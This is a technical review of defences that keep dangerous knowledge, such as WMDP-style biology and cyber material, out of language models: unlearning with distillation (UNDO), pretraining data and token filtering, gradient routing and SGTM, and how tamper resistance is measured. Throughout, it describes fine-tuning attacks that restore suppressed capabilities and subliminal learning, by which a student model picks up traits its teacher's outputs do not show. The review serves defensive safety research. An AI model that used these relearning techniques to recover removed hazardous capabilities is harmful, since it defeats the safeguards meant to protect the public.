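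Harmless text can also leak information to the student. Suppose a company has data centres in two cities and the defender wants to remove one location from the model. The training data includes a harmless sentence about the other data centre that begins "The company's data centre is in". A teacher that has learned both locations may give both cities a high probability as the next word, and the student will then learn both. Suppression therefore has to change the teacher's predictions even on this harmless sentence.

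Distillation failed in a small test with simple children's stories. The researchers trained a teacher to stop telling stories that involve trees, then distilled it into a new student, and the student relearned the topic easily. Trees appear in stories about many other things, so they are much harder to separate from the benign data than Korean is from English.

### UNDO: damaging only part of the network

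Unlearn-and-distill takes as many training steps as pretraining did. A cheaper variant called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, starts the student from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

θ_student = (1 − a) θ_suppressed + a b N

N is a set of random weights drawn from a standard distribution for initializing a network. The mixing coefficient a lies between 0 and 1, and b sets the strength of the noise. If a = 0, the student is the suppressed model. If a = 1 and b = 1, the student is a new random network, and UNDO becomes unlearn-and-distill. If b = 0, the formula only shrinks the weights.

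For example, if a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 with a noise value of −0.2 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.188. Nearly all of the change comes from shrinking the original weight. The researchers used b = 0.1 in most of their tests. They found that b mattered much less than a, and that low values of b worked about as well as b = 1, or better.

After the damage, the student trains on the suppressed model's predictions until it regains 95 per cent of the teacher's benign performance or has seen the whole pretraining dataset once. More damage takes longer to repair and gives more resistance. In the language experiment, resistance rose roughly in proportion to the training steps, and even a = 0.2 slowed relearning noticeably. In arithmetic, the benefit was clear only once a reached about 0.55. With a = 0.6, repair used about 35 per cent of the pretraining data for language and 20 per cent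 for arithmetic.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* reports that UNDO, at its strongest setting, matched the resistance of the filtered-data baseline with 60 to 80 per cent of the compute and labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. The compute figure is a ratio of training steps, but each distillation step also runs the teacher, which by the usual estimate adds a third to the computation when teacher and student are the same size. If the steps are otherwise equal, the range becomes about 80 to 107 per cent, and most of the saving disappears. The figure also excludes the compute used to train the original model, although a developer who discovers a problem after training has already used it.

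The labelling figure is probably the more important one. A developer filtering the data has to decide whether to keep each document, whereas UNDO needs only enough examples to suppress the teacher. The distillation is also easier to accept for companies that already distil large models into smaller ones, since they would only have to add the unlearning step.

On the same two tasks, UNDO with a = 0.6 resisted 500 steps of relearning better than RepNoise, sharpness-aware minimisation and UNDIAL. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains the network towards weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. UNDIAL unlearns by distillation but does not damage the network first.

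### Results on dangerous knowledge

The researchers also applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a public language model with 2 billion weights, and tested it on the biology and computer-security questions in WMDP. Before suppressing the teacher, they had another model turn the standard malicious and benign texts for WMDP into questions and answers in the same format. The original texts differ in many ways besides their subject, and the researchers suspected that unlearning methods had been separating the two sets by those differences.

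The researchers attacked the finished models by retraining them with various data mixtures, text formats and learning rates, and in some attacks they slightly damaged the weights first. UNDO slowed relearning in both subjects, whether MaxEnt or RMU had suppressed the teacher. RepNoise resisted several of the attacks but did much worse when the weights were damaged before retraining.

This evidence is weaker than the results for Korean and arithmetic because UNDO also made the model less capable, lowering its MMLU score by 4.88 per cent on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between benign performance and resistance. The researchers used only mild damage, with a = 0.25 and b = 0, because the model did not recover from heavier damage. The table gives the model's MMLU accuracy after distillation.

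| a | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At a = 0.6, the setting that had worked well in the small models, the score was no better than guessing, probably because the model had too little training. The researchers distilled the model on 300 million tokens, 0.015 per cent of the two trillion that Google used to train it, and they did not have Google's data. They expect a company with its own data and more computing power to do better. This is plausible, given how much data the small models needed for the same repair, but they did not test it.

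### Would filtering do as well?

In an online discussion of the method, one critic questioned whether it needs unlearning. The critic said that a model suppressed with RMU produces noise when a text looks harmful and otherwise predicts as before. Such a model therefore contains a hidden classifier, and distilling it resembles filtering the data with that classifier. A developer could instead train an ordinary classifier on the same small labelled sample and use it to remove the harmful parts of the pretraining data.

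The researchers replied that unlearning needs far fewer labels than filtering and acts on the model's behaviour. A developer can suppress a capability after seeing the model use it, check the result and try again before distilling the model. With filtering, the developer has to predict which documents will produce the capability and can check that prediction only after training.

The point about labels does not answer the objection because, as the critic noted, the classifier would label the rest of the data automatically. The example of the two data centres is a better answer to one version of the proposal, in which the developer filters the text but still distils from the original model. That model's predictions on the remaining text can reveal what the filter removed. This problem disappears if the new model learns directly from the filtered text, without a teacher. The choice then depends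 on whether distilling from a suppressed model removes more of the capability than filtering with a good classifier. The researchers said they had not compared a suppressed model's predictions on harmless text with the original's.

The critic also thought UNDO used a lot of compute for what it achieved, since closing half the gap between ordinary unlearning and the filtered-data baseline took around 30 per cent of the compute for training from scratch. The critic guessed that aiming noise at particular weights would take much less compute, and the researchers agreed that this was promising. The critic accepted that a low-compute run with little damage could be a useful trial before a full distillation.

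Bruce Lee, the lead author, later became more pessimistic about low-compute unlearning in general. Lee argued that a network does not store a capability in a separate, removable part, because the same weights support many behaviours. Lasting removal therefore requires enough damage to the weights, but that damage is not sufficient. The amount needed probably depends on the model's size, how long it was trained and the capability itself, so the defender still has to restore benign performance and then attack the result.

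### Distance between the weights

If damage is necessary, the distance between the original and the unlearned weights should help predict resistance. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found this pattern in image classifiers. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then tried to make it forget 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. They chose unusual pictures because a network classifies typical ones correctly whether or not it trained on them. A network trained from scratch without the 500 pictures recognised slightly under half of them.

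Several unlearning methods brought accuracy on these pictures down to about 50 per cent, roughly the same as the network trained from scratch. The researchers then fine-tuned all the networks on the retained images alone. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100 per cent in the unlearned networks but stayed at about 50 per cent in the network trained from scratch, so the retained images could not have supplied the missing information. Fine-tuning on other images of the same kind, which the networks had never trained on, restored less accuracy.

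The methods that failed had moved the weights only a short way, as measured by

d = ‖θ_original − θ_unlearned‖

Methods that moved the weights further generally resisted retraining better. Siddiqui and colleagues also tested networks along a straight line between the original weights and the new ones. Accuracy collapsed partway along the line from the original network to the one trained from scratch, but not along the line to a network unlearned with SCRUB, one of the methods that failed. The SCRUB network had stayed in the same low-loss region as the original, so retraining could easily move it back toward the original.

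They then designed methods to increase the distance. One adds random noise to every weight and repairs the network by training it on the retained images, much like UNDO without a teacher. Another adds a term to the loss that directly favours larger distances. Both resisted relearning much better than the older methods. TAR, the language-model defence that trains against simulated attacks, added no protection in this setting. The most resistant networks also had the lowest test accuracy.

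Distance cannot fully explain resistance to relearning, because ruining a network can also move it a long way. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation on language models with 1 and 3 billion weights that had unlearned facts about invented authors. Selective pruning, which sets chosen weights to zero, moved the larger model about 127 times as far as NPO did. Yet relearning attacks raised the pruned model's score on the forgotten facts by 0.204 on average, compared with 0.106 for NPO. Across 30 unlearned models that still worked properly, the rank correlation between distance and the amount relearned was only −0.36, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less relearning.

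A measure of which weights had moved did better, with a correlation of −0.78. It scores each weight by its size and by how active its input is on malicious text compared with benign text. Let F be the list of these scores, R the list with the two kinds of text swapped, and D the squared change in each weight. The measure is

gap = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional. The gap is large when unlearning changes the weights that matter for the malicious task and spares those that matter for benign ones. To check that their own unlearning method was not producing the result, the researchers left it out and got −0.74 for the gap and −0.10 for distance.

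One possible reason location matters is that a weight gets no gradient while its input is zero, so benign data cannot restore weights whose inputs are active only on malicious text. This argument is weaker against an attacker who has malicious data, because that data activates those inputs again. The researchers' own pruning method limited the average rise in score to 0.058 on the larger model, but reduced general usefulness to 0.555, compared with 0.658 for a model trained without the forgotten facts.

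UNDO damages the network indiscriminately, which may be why repairing it takes so much compute. UNDO's advantage over plain noise is that a teacher model guides the repair towards useful behaviour.

### Can a student inherit what its teacher hides?

Unlearn-and-distill assumes that a student learns only what its teacher's outputs express. Research on subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from apparently unrelated training data, challenges that assumption. For example, a language model trained on number sequences written by a model that prefers owls may start to prefer owls too. Alex Cloud, who also worked on UNDO, described the effect with other colleagues in 2025.

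Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated one of the original experiments on a small network with 13 outputs. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits using ten of the outputs, one for each digit, and the other three had no assigned meaning. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned only to copy the teacher's other three outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55.3 per cent of handwritten digits on average, although its training included no digit images or labels.

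The explanation depends on the shared starting point. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive it for a teacher that has taken a single training step, and a simplified version fits in a few lines. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, g the gradient of the digit loss there, and J the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on the meaningless outputs. The teacher moves to θ₀ − εg, where ε is its learning rate, so its meaningless outputs change by about −εJg. A student that reduces its squared error on these outputs with learning rate η takes the step

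Δθ = −ηε JᵀJg

and its digit loss changes by approximately

g · Δθ = −ηε ‖Jg‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's digit loss falls or stays the same. If the student starts from different weights, its g and J are different too, so the product is no longer a squared length and the loss can rise or fall.

A weak version of the effect persists over the many steps of real training. Kitkana and Arora found that 78 per cent of the student's steps also reduced the digit loss, although the gradients for copying the outputs and for classifying digits were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When they removed the part of each step that helped with digits, digit accuracy fell to 10.1 per cent, about the same as guessing, but the student copied the meaningless outputs just as accurately.

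Capabilities can pass between language models in this way too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a model with 35 billion weights to predict the outputs of a small random network, a skill it could not have learned in pretraining. They then trained a second copy of the original model on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text, with all digits and task words filtered out. The student's predictions explained 38 per cent of the variation in the random network's outputs, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher's and 27 per cent for a simple linear formula. When a student was trained on the words the teacher chose instead of its probabilities, its predictions explained none of the variation. UNDO also trains its students on a teacher's probabilities.

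A shared starting point strengthens the effect but is not necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) reported that preferences for animals also passed between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. With number sequences, transfer between different models was usually far weaker than transfer within the same model. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 per cent of students had a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, these figures were 19 per cent and 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found much weaker transfer between different models.

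When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and a shared origin gave no consistent advantage. Much of this transfer was visible in the probabilities themselves, since the teacher gave animal names a higher probability even in text that did not mention animals. In a related test that used only the teacher's ten or so most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer, and almost none passed from a smaller model to a larger one. One practical lesson for a defender is to check a suppressed teacher's probabilities on ordinary text as well as its answers to malicious questions.

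These findings are mostly reassuring for unlearn-and-distill. The student starts from new random weights, and the measured relearning speeds make a large hidden transfer unlikely when the teacher is well suppressed. The defender should still make sure that the student does not start from the original model's initial random weights.

A partly noised student has much more in common with its teacher. If the trained weights and the noise have a similar spread, the student's weights before distillation have a correlation of about 0.99 with the teacher's at a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, and 0.93 at a = 0.8. In the WMDP experiment, with b = 0, every weight was exactly three quarters of the teacher's. Distillation may then undo some of the damage to weights that once served the malicious task. For a student close to its teacher, the derivation in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* implies that each small step on the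 squared error moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, including these weights if they also affect benign outputs.

No experiment has yet separated this pull from the simpler problem that some of the old weights survive the noise. In the output-matching experiment, the teacher was a baseline with no Korean ability to suppress, so the fast relearning at a = 0 shows that surviving weights are enough to cause it. Repeating UNDO with the same baseline as the teacher would show how much the suppressed teacher adds to relearning speed at intermediate values of a.

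## Keeping the malicious task out during pretraining

UNDO approximates a model that never saw the malicious data. A developer who has not yet started pretraining can train such a model directly by first removing malicious documents from the training data. The hard part is finding them among hundreds of millions of others.

O'Brien and colleagues did this for the biology knowledge that WMDP tests. Their filter has two stages:

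1. **Keywords.** A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the malicious subject, then checked that each term was relevant on its own. The final list has 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of them go straight into the training data, as about 92 per cent did.
2. **Classifier.** A much smaller model, ModernBERT, reads the flagged documents and rejects those whose estimated probability of being malicious exceeds a threshold.

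The whole filter added less than 1 per cent to the training computation because the classifier processes so few documents. O'Brien and colleagues also tried the keyword list alone, rejecting every flagged document. Each model had a main training stage on web text and a final stage, a tenth as long, with more science and instructions. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice, so that all models trained on the same amount of text.

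### Benign scores and resistance

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The two WMDP columns use the subsets that O'Brien and colleagues built to prevent guessing from the answer choices. The last column averages MMLU and three tests of language and common sense.

| Filter, main stage | Filter, final stage | WMDP, choices shown | WMDP, choices hidden | MMLU | Benign average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
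| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keywords | Both stages | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

With the choices hidden, all three filtered models scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Filtering did little harm to performance on the benign tests. It probably did not improve the models either, since nearly all of the gain in the third row comes from one test, LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

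The attack consisted of two full fine-tuning runs and two LoRA runs on the malicious papers, each lasting 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Filtering was compared mainly with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to turn the activations of malicious text away from their original directions. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the existing defences for trained models. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' WMDP scores unchanged, as expected if those models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

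O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. They expect good data to be scarcer than compute. Building the WMDP questions and document collections cost over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to collect.

### Where filtering needs other safeguards

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of malicious papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, but models with circuit breaking did not, so the two defences complement each other. Fine-tuning a model and then giving it the abstract still defeated every combination of defences. The damage may be limited where the attacker could read the abstract themselves, but a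 model that searches the web by itself is a greater concern.

Adding false information did not help. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the malicious papers with wrong facts and mixed the altered papers into the final training stage. This slowed relearning slightly on one test, but tended to raise the score on others. They suspect that the altered papers made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

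Filtering also seems to work poorly against behaviour that requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two 1.7-billion-weight chatbots from another group, one of them trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered chatbot was only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. They think filtering works poorly here because a model can learn to comply or to be rude from almost anything, whereas facts about a virus come from a small number of documents.

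### What the filter loses and what it misses

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the labelling problem with results from this filter's keyword list alone. On a test set of about 30,000 documents, the list flagged roughly 24,100, including 10,600 of the 10,800 malicious ones. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that were malicious, was 44 per cent. Its recall, the share of malicious documents that it flagged, was 98 per cent.

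The precision on real web text was probably much lower. Llama labelled only 11 per cent of about 75,000 keyword-flagged web documents as malicious. The classifier's rejection rate was consistent with this. At a 50 per cent probability threshold, it rejected 0.94 per cent of the main training documents, about a ninth of the 8.42 per cent that the keyword list flagged. The two precision figures imply roughly the following for every million documents.

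| | 44% precision | 11% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Documents removed | 84,200 | 84,200 |
| Malicious documents removed | 37,100 | 9,600 |
| Harmless documents removed | 47,100 | 74,600 |
| Malicious documents missed, at 98% recall | 680 | 180 |

The harmless documents that the filter removes are mostly about subjects close to the malicious task. Its keyword list includes "inactivated vaccine", "coronaviruses" and "bioinformatics", so it can reject an article that explains a vaccination campaign.

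The number of missed documents is less certain, because the 98 per cent applies mainly to scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The keyword list had already flagged every malicious web page in the test set, so the test could not count the malicious pages that the list missed. A forum post that explains a technique in everyday words might contain none of the 6,178 terms.

Moving the classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires better labels, finer labels, or a training method that still works when some labels are missing.

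### Filtering single tokens

A local history might devote one paragraph to how doctors treated an epidemic. A document filter has to keep or reject the whole text, while a token filter can remove the medical words and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, with medicine as the malicious subject and biology as the closest benign one. The training loss becomes

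L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

where mₜ is 0 if token xₜ is medical and 1 otherwise. The model still reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. A stricter version also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so that the model never sees it.

Rathi and Radford first labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to suitable neighbouring tokens. They then trained a small classifier on these examples and used it to label the full training set. The classifier's labels differed from the original ones on about 11 per cent of tokens.

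Token filtering preserved more biology knowledge than document filtering when both removed the same amount of medical knowledge. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with placeholders predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. For both methods, the gap in computation widened as the models grew.

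These ratios describe the models before any attack, and the differences in relearning were much smaller. To match the unfiltered model on medical papers, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens against the placeholder version as against RMU. Against document filtering, the attacker needed 1.5 times as many.

When Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Removing more borderline tokens can compensate for a poor classifier, though it somewhat reduces benign performance. Larger models recover more of that lost performance from the remaining text.

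In a test with 1.8-billion-weight chatbots, filtering with placeholders made refusal training more effective, despite the objection that a filtered model might not recognise what it should refuse. After refusal training, the model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

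### Gradient routing

Filtering lets every missed document teach the whole network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed training on the malicious data but controlling which part of the network learns from it, then deleting that part. For an activation a, the method computes

a′ = m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The output is therefore a whatever m is. With m = 1, the example can change the weights that produce a, and with m = 0 it cannot do so through this activation. The developer chooses m separately for each kind of data and each part of the network.

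Cloud and colleagues tested the idea on a network with 28 million weights that learned to write children's stories. The fifth of the stories that were about trees and forests served as the malicious data. Filtering resisted retraining best when all of these were labeled, but gradient routing did better than filtering when some were not, even after the attacker retrained on 64 tree stories. The model became worse at other stories as more data went through the routing.

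In a larger test, on a network with 700 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 words related to viruses, such as "influenza" and "genome". Deleting the reserved units raised the loss on malicious biology texts by 1.69, and raised it even more on ordinary text. After a short repair on ordinary text and retraining on two malicious documents, the increases were 0.18 on malicious text and 0.03 on ordinary text. Most of the initial effect was therefore general damage. When they left the 20 routed words out of the measurement, the remaining increase on malicious text was still 0.17, so the reserved units had learned more than those words.

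### Selective gradient masking, step by step

Shilov and colleagues' version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), blocks updates to weights instead of the gradients that pass through activations. This disturbs training less because gradients can still pass through the ordinary part and reach reserved weights in earlier layers. It also prevents labelled malicious data from updating some shared weights that the original method allowed it to update.

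1. In every layer, reserve a few units and one attention head, a component that brings in information from other tokens. Call their weights θ_R and all other weights θ_O.
2. On examples labelled malicious, run the whole network and compute all the gradients, but set those for θ_O to zero. Only θ_R changes.
3. On examples labelled benign, set θ_R to zero while the network makes its predictions. Only θ_O changes, and it learns to work without the reserved part.
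4. On unlabelled examples, train the whole network normally.
5. After training, set θ_R to zero permanently and release the model.

The reserved part can be small because in step 2 it works alongside the ordinary part, which already handles grammar and general knowledge. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 units in each layer. They labelled only a tenth of the benign articles as benign and left the rest unlabelled.

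### Why unlabelled malicious examples follow

In step 4, an unlabelled malicious example can change every weight, but it does less harm than expected. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Labelled examples build useful features in the reserved part. Those features also help predict similar unlabelled examples, so the error is smaller and the ordinary part has less to learn.

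A network with one reserved weight r and one ordinary weight o shows the effect. On malicious examples, the network outputs r + o, the correct output is 1, and the loss is ½(r + o − 1)². The loss has the same gradient, r + o − 1, with respect to both weights, so they rise at the same rate until the error is gone.

| Situation before training on unlabelled malicious examples | Final o, and output after deleting r |
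|---|---|
| No reserved weight, as with a filter that misses these examples | 1 |
| r = 0, because there were no labelled examples | 0.5 |
| r = 0.9, learned from labelled examples | 0.05 |

In a real network, the reserved weights can also receive the larger share of each update. Shilov and colleagues ran test examples through a trained model without masking and measured each gradient relative to the size of the weights. Malicious examples mainly affected the reserved weights, but the ordinary weights received only slightly larger gradients from benign examples than from malicious ones.

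Results from an older design called DEMix, which lacks this effect, support the explanation. DEMix sends labelled malicious text to one module and everything else to another, so the malicious module does not help predict unlabelled text. It failed the children's-story test at every level of incomplete labelling.

### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues first trained a network with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the malicious data. When 1 per cent of the Spanish stories were unlabelled, SGTM removed the network's ability in Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter. A filter that missed the same 1 per cent left the network noticeably better at Spanish. SGTM made the network slightly worse at English, but at any given level of English, the network was worse at Spanish with SGTM than with the imperfect filter.

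Leakage is the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to match the SGTM model's loss, divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens the SGTM model was trained on. With a fifth of the Spanish data unlabelled, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens and reached the loss an ordinary model reaches after 965,000, so leakage was about 0.7 per cent. It stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish data unlabelled.

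Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. This is encouraging, but the range covers only an eightfold increase in size, and Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English because so many of its words are different.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In the second, more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with biology articles as the malicious data. Wikipedia's own topic classifier supplied the labels, but articles on other subjects still contained some biology. Weak filtering removed the biology articles, and strict filtering also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

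The table expresses each loss as a compute penalty, the share of computation an unfiltered model could save and still predict the text equally well. The last column gives the number of biology tokens an attacker needed to lower the model's biology loss to the unfiltered model's.

| Method | Penalty, general subjects | Penalty, neighbouring subjects | Tokens to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filtering | −10% | 7% | 85 million |
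| Strict filtering | −15% | 67% | 92 million |
| SGTM | 6% | 38% | 92 million |

The filters have negative penalties on general subjects because the computation they freed went to training on more articles about history, culture and geography. *Beyond Data Filtering* gives SGTM's general penalty as 6 per cent in one place and 5 per cent in another. On biology, the penalty was 99 per cent for SGTM and about 95 per cent for each filter.

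RMU, applied to the unfiltered model, resisted relearning for only 13 million tokens. SGTM's advantage over weak filtering is much smaller, at 350 training steps against 325. Its clearest advantage is over strict filtering, which resisted relearning for just as long but lost far more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

SGTM's slightly worse general performance could have contributed to its resistance. To check, Shilov and colleagues attacked earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that were about as good at general subjects as SGTM. In this comparison, SGTM resisted the attack for about as long as weak filtering, but its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the biology knowledge was removed only superficially.

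### Suppression on top of filtering

The rejected documents can also serve as examples of what the model should not learn. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models with up to about a billion weights on filtered data. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the rejected documents:

θ ← θ + cη∇L_mal(θ)

The factor c, usually 5, makes this step larger than an ordinary one. Raising the malicious loss after training often damages a model, but here ordinary training continues and can repair the damage to its benign abilities.

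Glarou and Jaggi then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to match the unfiltered model on such papers. The largest model needed 0.10 million with document filtering, 0.15 million with RMU applied after filtering, 0.23 million with token filtering and 2.09 million with suppression. Suppression required three times as many tokens as document filtering in the smallest model, rising to twenty times as many in the largest. It barely changed loss on general text, but it made the model somewhat worse at biology than filtering alone did.

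Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 per cent of the amount used in pretraining. It is also far below the 92 million in the Wikipedia experiment, but the attacker had to match a different baseline in each test. The Wikipedia baseline had trained on about 137 million tokens of the same kind of biology article that the attacker used, so it was hard to match. Glarou and Jaggi's baseline had trained on educational web pages, so an attacker who trains on medical papers can probably narrow the gap quickly just by learning how such papers are written. Neither count shows how much data an attacker would need to make a model useful for a dangerous task.

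### What small models and early decisions leave open

The SGTM models are too small for WMDP to give meaningful results, so the evidence for them comes from losses on text. Larger models may behave differently. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models got larger, but they warn that the trend could reverse if a very capable model can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a search result.

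These methods all select data by subject, which is only a rough guide to the skills the data teaches. A model might learn to plan laboratory work from texts on harmless chemistry and general problem-solving, which a biology filter would not remove. Much of the text a filter does remove as dangerous is also useful to doctors and vaccine researchers.

Developers of specialised biology models already rely on filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the makers of Evo 2, which models genomes, left viruses that infect eukaryotes (which include humans, other animals and plants) out of its training data. The makers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. The paper says that whether such models resist retraining is untested, although earlier work showed that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the missing genomes could restore some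 capabilities of concern.

A developer also has to choose the malicious task before training starts, and must train again to add another. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model for about five days on 128 processors, and a leading company's model would take far longer.

SGTM gives the developer somewhat more freedom, because one training run can produce a full version for trusted users and, after deletion, a reduced version for everyone else. With the main experiment's settings, the full version was poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85 per cent. Looser masking lowered this penalty to 30 per cent, but it also lowered the reduced version's penalty to 88 per cent, so that version kept more biology.

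## How resistance is measured and what comparative tests found

Relearning figures for filtered models are hard to compare because each study used a different baseline. Defences for finished models are just as hard to compare because developers choose their own attack, score and stopping point. Researchers who later applied the same attack to several defences mostly reached less favourable conclusions than the developers did.

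### What a sound test reports

To check the three requirements for a good defence, researchers need to report:

1. benign performance at release, compared with the original model's
2. benign performance after someone retrains the model for a harmless task, again compared with the original's
3. malicious performance at many points during an attack, along with benign performance at the same points
4. the same curves for an undefended model and, where possible, for a filtered-data baseline.

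The undefended model's curve shows whether the attack was strong enough to test the defense. In some of the GSU tests on Qwen3.5-2B, for example, even the undefended model learned almost nothing, so the defended model's low score was little evidence of resistance.

The filtered-data baseline matters most when the defence removes a capability the model already had, because the undefended model then starts with a high score and can't be used to measure relearning speed. When the model never had the capability, as in the car example, the undefended model is the baseline.

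The attack also has to be as strong as a real attacker could make it, which means trying several learning rates and random seeds and training for a long time. Zloczower and colleagues borrow a check that Carlini and colleagues recommended in 2019 for inputs designed to fool a classifier. Researchers should plot the attacker's success against the number of steps and confirm that doubling the steps does not increase it.

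### Three ways to summarise an attack

Suppose researchers attack a defended model and an undefended one on a task that neither could do at release. The original benign score was 60 per cent. The table gives invented scores, in per cent. Its last column gives the similarity gap ratio, which compares the two malicious scores.

| Attack steps | Undefended, malicious | Defended, malicious | Defended, benign | Ratio |
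|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 59 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 58 | 40 |
| 100 | 60 | 48 | 56 | 20 |
| 200 | 64 | 61 | 52 | 5 |
| 400 | 65 | 66 | 47 | −2 |

Steps to recovery is the number of training steps before the malicious score reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 60 per cent, the undefended model reaches it by step 100 and the defended one by step 200, so the defence doubles the number of steps the attacker needs. With a threshold of 30 per cent, both models reach it by step 50, so the measure shows no delay.

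The highest malicious score at usable utility excludes any point at which the attack has damaged the model too much. In their gradient-sealing study, Li and colleagues required the model to keep at least 90 per cent of its original benign score, which would be 54 per cent in this example. The defended model meets that standard only up to step 100, so its highest usable score is 48 per cent. If the undefended model stays usable throughout, its highest usable score is 65 per cent. The invented defence looks strong on this measure because the attacker can reach 66 per cent only by damaging the model beyond the allowed limit.

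The similarity gap ratio comes from the IMMA paper on image generators. If U is the malicious score after an attack, then

ratio = 100 × (U_undefended − U_defended) / U_undefended

At step 100, the ratio is 100 × (60 − 48)/60 = 20. A ratio of zero means the defence made no difference, and a negative ratio means the defended model learned the malicious task better than the undefended one. For image generators, U is the similarity between the attacked model's pictures and a set of reference pictures.

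The ratio in the example falls from 40 to −2 as the attack continues, so a published ratio means little without the length of the attack. The ratio also doesn't reflect absolute scores, since 5 and 4 per cent give the same ratio as 60 and 48 per cent. On a four-choice test, a model that has learned nothing scores about 25 per cent, so if the undefended model reaches 60 per cent, the highest ratio one can expect is about 58, not 100.

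*TamperTest*, a framework for testing open-weight models, tracks a model throughout fine-tuning and proposes summarising the results in a single number, the "tamper resistance integral". This makes defences easy to rank but doesn't show when they fail. A defence that keeps the malicious score at zero for half the attack before it jumps to 60 has the same average as one that holds it at 30 throughout, but only the first would protect a model against someone who gives up early.

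### How RMU scored both 35 and 62 per cent

Two studies from 2026 attacked models protected with RMU, which redirects the hidden states of malicious text, and measured the models' accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. RMU appeared durable in one study and almost useless in the other.

| | Li and colleagues | Rosati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Zephyr-7B | Llama 3 chatbot with 8 billion weights |
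| Attack data | Biology documents | WMDP biology questions |
| Learning rate | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Data per step | 16 passages of up to 512 tokens | 6 questions |
| Undefended model | 65.4% after 125 steps | 65.1% after 30 steps |
| RMU | 34.8% after 125 steps | 62.5% after 40 steps |
| Number of runs | 1 | 3 |

The first attack lasted 150 steps, with a measurement every 25. The highest usable score for RMU was 34.2 per cent, slightly lower than its score at step 125, so by then the model must have lost more than a tenth of its original accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

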